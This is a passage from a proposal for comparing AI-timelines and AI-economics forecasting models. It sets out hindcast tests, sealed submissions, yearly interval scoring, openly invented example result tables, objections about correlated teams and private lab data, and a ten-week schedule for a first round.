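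Time horizons show how hard it is to freeze the data properly. METR first published them in March 2025, so nobody could have used them in 2022 or 2024. METR has since measured older systems, and a team may use those measurements if it labels the result as a test with hindsight.

The choice of period matters as well. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gives doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Projecting from there to November 2026 gives:

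| Doubling time | Projected time horizon |
|---|---|
| 210 days | 7.5 hours |
| 185 days | 10 hours |
| 135 days | 23 hours |
| Measured by Kinniment and colleagues | up to 27 hours |

A modeler at the end of 2024 had no data for the third row and would have projected about a third of the measured value. The comparison is rough because the November measurement used new, harder tasks.

Each team runs the hindcast twice, once with the input forecasts people had at the time and once with the actual growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency. If only the second run is accurate, the equations were probably adequate and the input forecasts were wrong. Davidson's original forecast may be such a case, because it assumed a low rate of algorithmic progress.

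Even a careful hindcast is weak evidence, since every team knows what happened and may have chosen equations that fit it. To limit this bias, each team writes down in advance its rule for deriving parameters from data, and the coordinators apply that rule to the frozen data.

### Sealed submissions and yearly scores

The coordinators keep all first submissions sealed and open them on the same day. The teams then discuss the results and may submit again with a written reason for each change. Both versions stay public. Withholding names, as in the reopening trial, would do little here because the modelers know one another's work.

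Most of the outputs concern distant years, so each team also forecasts some quantities for the coming December. These include the longest time horizon on a named METR test, the largest training run, the revenue of the leading AI company and US productivity growth. The coordinators score the forecasts every January with the weighted interval score.

Each question should name the version of the test, the success rate and whether unreleased models count. In January, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 60 percent range of 15 to 40 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), published in March, raised the estimate to over 100 hours because a new model had reached about 12 hours in February. The 27 hours METR reported in November are close to the January forecast, but METR had changed the tasks and measured only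 public models. Whether the revision was a mistake therefore depends on how comparable the tests are.

The scoring rule must also specify how to combine scores across questions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put progress at 58 to 66 percent of the predicted pace when it averaged over categories, but averaging over individual predictions gave 75 percent, and their median was 84 percent. Later data raised the main estimate from about 65 to 75 percent. The protocol fixes both the method of combining scores and the cutoff date for new data.

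Good measurements may become too expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and cost more than a million dollars. If METR stops publishing a measure, the coordinators drop any question that depends on it, because a substitute chosen afterward could favor one team.

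### A results table

The following numbers are invented. They show median dates for top-expert AI:

| | Own best case | Slow, weak | Slow, strong | Fast, weak | Fast, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2030 | 2040 | 2032 | 2033 | 2029 |
| Model B | 2035 | 2045 | 2040 | 2034 | 2031 |
| Model C | 2030 | 2036 | 2031 | 2032 | 2029 |

Model D is an economic model that takes the dates as an input. The other outputs are for 2035:

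| | Median takeoff, own best case | GDP growth | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 14 months | not modeled | not modeled |
| Model B | 60 months | 4% | 52% |
| Model C | 10 months | not modeled | not modeled |
| Model D, AI arrives in 2030 | not modeled | 9% | 45% |
| Model D, AI arrives in 2035 | not modeled | 3% | 55% |

Models A and B are two years apart in the "fast, strong" scenario but eight years apart in "slow, strong". The organizer should find out why Model B depends so heavily on computing power, perhaps because researchers in the model need more of it for each experiment. The run with fixed computing power would test this. Models B and D give similar economic growth if AI arrives in 2035, so much of the gap between 4 and 9 percent growth may come from different arrival dates. A full results table would include the 10th and 90th percentile dates, which would probably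 differ more between models than the medians do.

### Objections

#### There are few teams, and they are closely tied

The existing models are linked by more than shared data. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions another timelines model by a METR researcher that is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. According to CFG, members of several groups that write AI scenarios have also met regularly to critique one another's work.

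Suppose eight teams take part and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. They are then equivalent to 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.6), or about 1.5, independent teams. Eight more teams of the same kind would raise this only to 1.6. The organizer should therefore spend money on different kinds of models, for example by paying skeptical economists such as Moll and Imas to turn their reasons for delay into equations. Each team also lists the code, data and advisers it shares with other teams.

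#### There is no agreed theory

AI researchers disagree about what has driven progress so far, whereas climate modelers agree on the basic physics even though they disagree about clouds. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) concludes that more computation produced most of the advances at the frontier, while Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated in recent years. The two may be describing different models, since the paper leaves out reasoning models. The paper also overstates the contribution of computation if it relied on public estimates of training compute that were too high.

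Comparing AI models can be useful even without a theory, because macroeconomists disagreed about theory too and still found which assumptions made their models differ. Testing the AI models with both explanations of past progress would show how much the choice of explanation changes the forecasts. The lack of a theory is still a good reason not to treat the spread of their forecasts as the full uncertainty.

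#### The best data are private

This objection is serious. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, which modelers need to estimate whether progress will keep accelerating. A team with access to such data could be right for reasons nobody else can check.

Teams with private data should therefore submit two runs, one with public data only and one with everything they know. The difference would show how much the private data matter without revealing them. Companies have also begun to publish more. Kaplan released a curve of how well Anthropic's models predict text after their first stage of training, in response to a similar curve from OpenAI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures, checked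 by outside evaluators, on how much research AI performs and how developers divide their computing power. The figures would be more useful for a comparison if several companies used the same definitions.

#### The outcomes are too distant to score

Yearly scores can expose bad inputs and overconfident teams, but they can't show that a forecast of GDP growth in 2040 is right. A model of AI progress could be right about the next few years but wrong about what happens once AI does all the research, just as a solar model with a cost floor can be right until costs reach the floor. Economic forecasts will be the hardest to check, because AI's effect on growth has to be large before it can be distinguished from ordinary variation.

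#### An average would have false authority

A headline such as "eight models agree on 2031" would be misleading. If the teams' errors have a correlation of 0.6, treating the eight teams as independent makes the margin of error 2.3 times too small, even if the analyst knows how large a single team's errors usually are. If the analyst has to estimate that size from the spread of the eight results, the margin will be 3.6 times too small, because the spread leaves out the errors the teams share. The coordinators therefore publish no average date. For readers who need a single probability, they publish a linear opinion pool, which preserves the disagreement between forecasts, and weight each family of related models equally. Journalists may still calculate their own average, so every summary should present the individual forecasts first.

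#### The models will be out of date

CFG worked on its scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025 and had to keep revising them as AI advanced. The forecasts that Lifland and colleagues published in August were out of date by November. A comparison that takes a year would therefore be mostly of historical interest, and it could finish too late to matter if AI takes over AI research in 2027.

A round should take ten weeks:

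| Weeks | Step |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Coordinators publish the draft and revise it after public comments |
| 3 | Teams submit their own best cases, then receive the common inputs |
| 4–7 | Teams run the scenarios, diagnostic runs and hindcasts |
| 8 | Coordinators open all submissions, and the teams discuss them |
| 9 | Teams submit again |
| 10 | Coordinators publish both sets of results |

Teams may not change their models between weeks 3 and 9 except to correct mistakes. If new evidence makes a scenario impossible, the coordinators publish the runs but mark that scenario as outdated. The diagnostic runs will stay useful longer than the predicted dates, because they show how a model works.

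### A first small round

The first round needs only three models: the AI Futures Model, Davidson's model and *GATE*. Two teams run each model. Each team submits its own best case, the "slow, weak" and "fast, strong" scenarios, and the runs with computing power fixed or AI's effect on research turned off. One pair of teams exchanges parameters. If each team takes as long as a typical group did in the reopening trial, the six teams will need about 400 hours in total, plus the coordinators' time.

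This round could settle whether the models still disagree when they use the same inputs. If Davidson's model and the AI Futures Model come within a year of each other on both scenarios, the choice between their equations matters little for those dates, and better measurements of AI's effect on research would be more useful than another timelines model. The round could also show whether the very fast growth in *GATE* depends on assuming that investors know the future, because its operators can turn on its uncertainty setting.

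Two teams per model are too few to measure the team effect precisely, but they can reveal a very large one. If two teams run the same model on the same scenario and their median dates differ by five years, the organizer should find out why before inviting anyone else. The cause may be an ambiguous sentence in the protocol, which would distort the results of every team that joined later.
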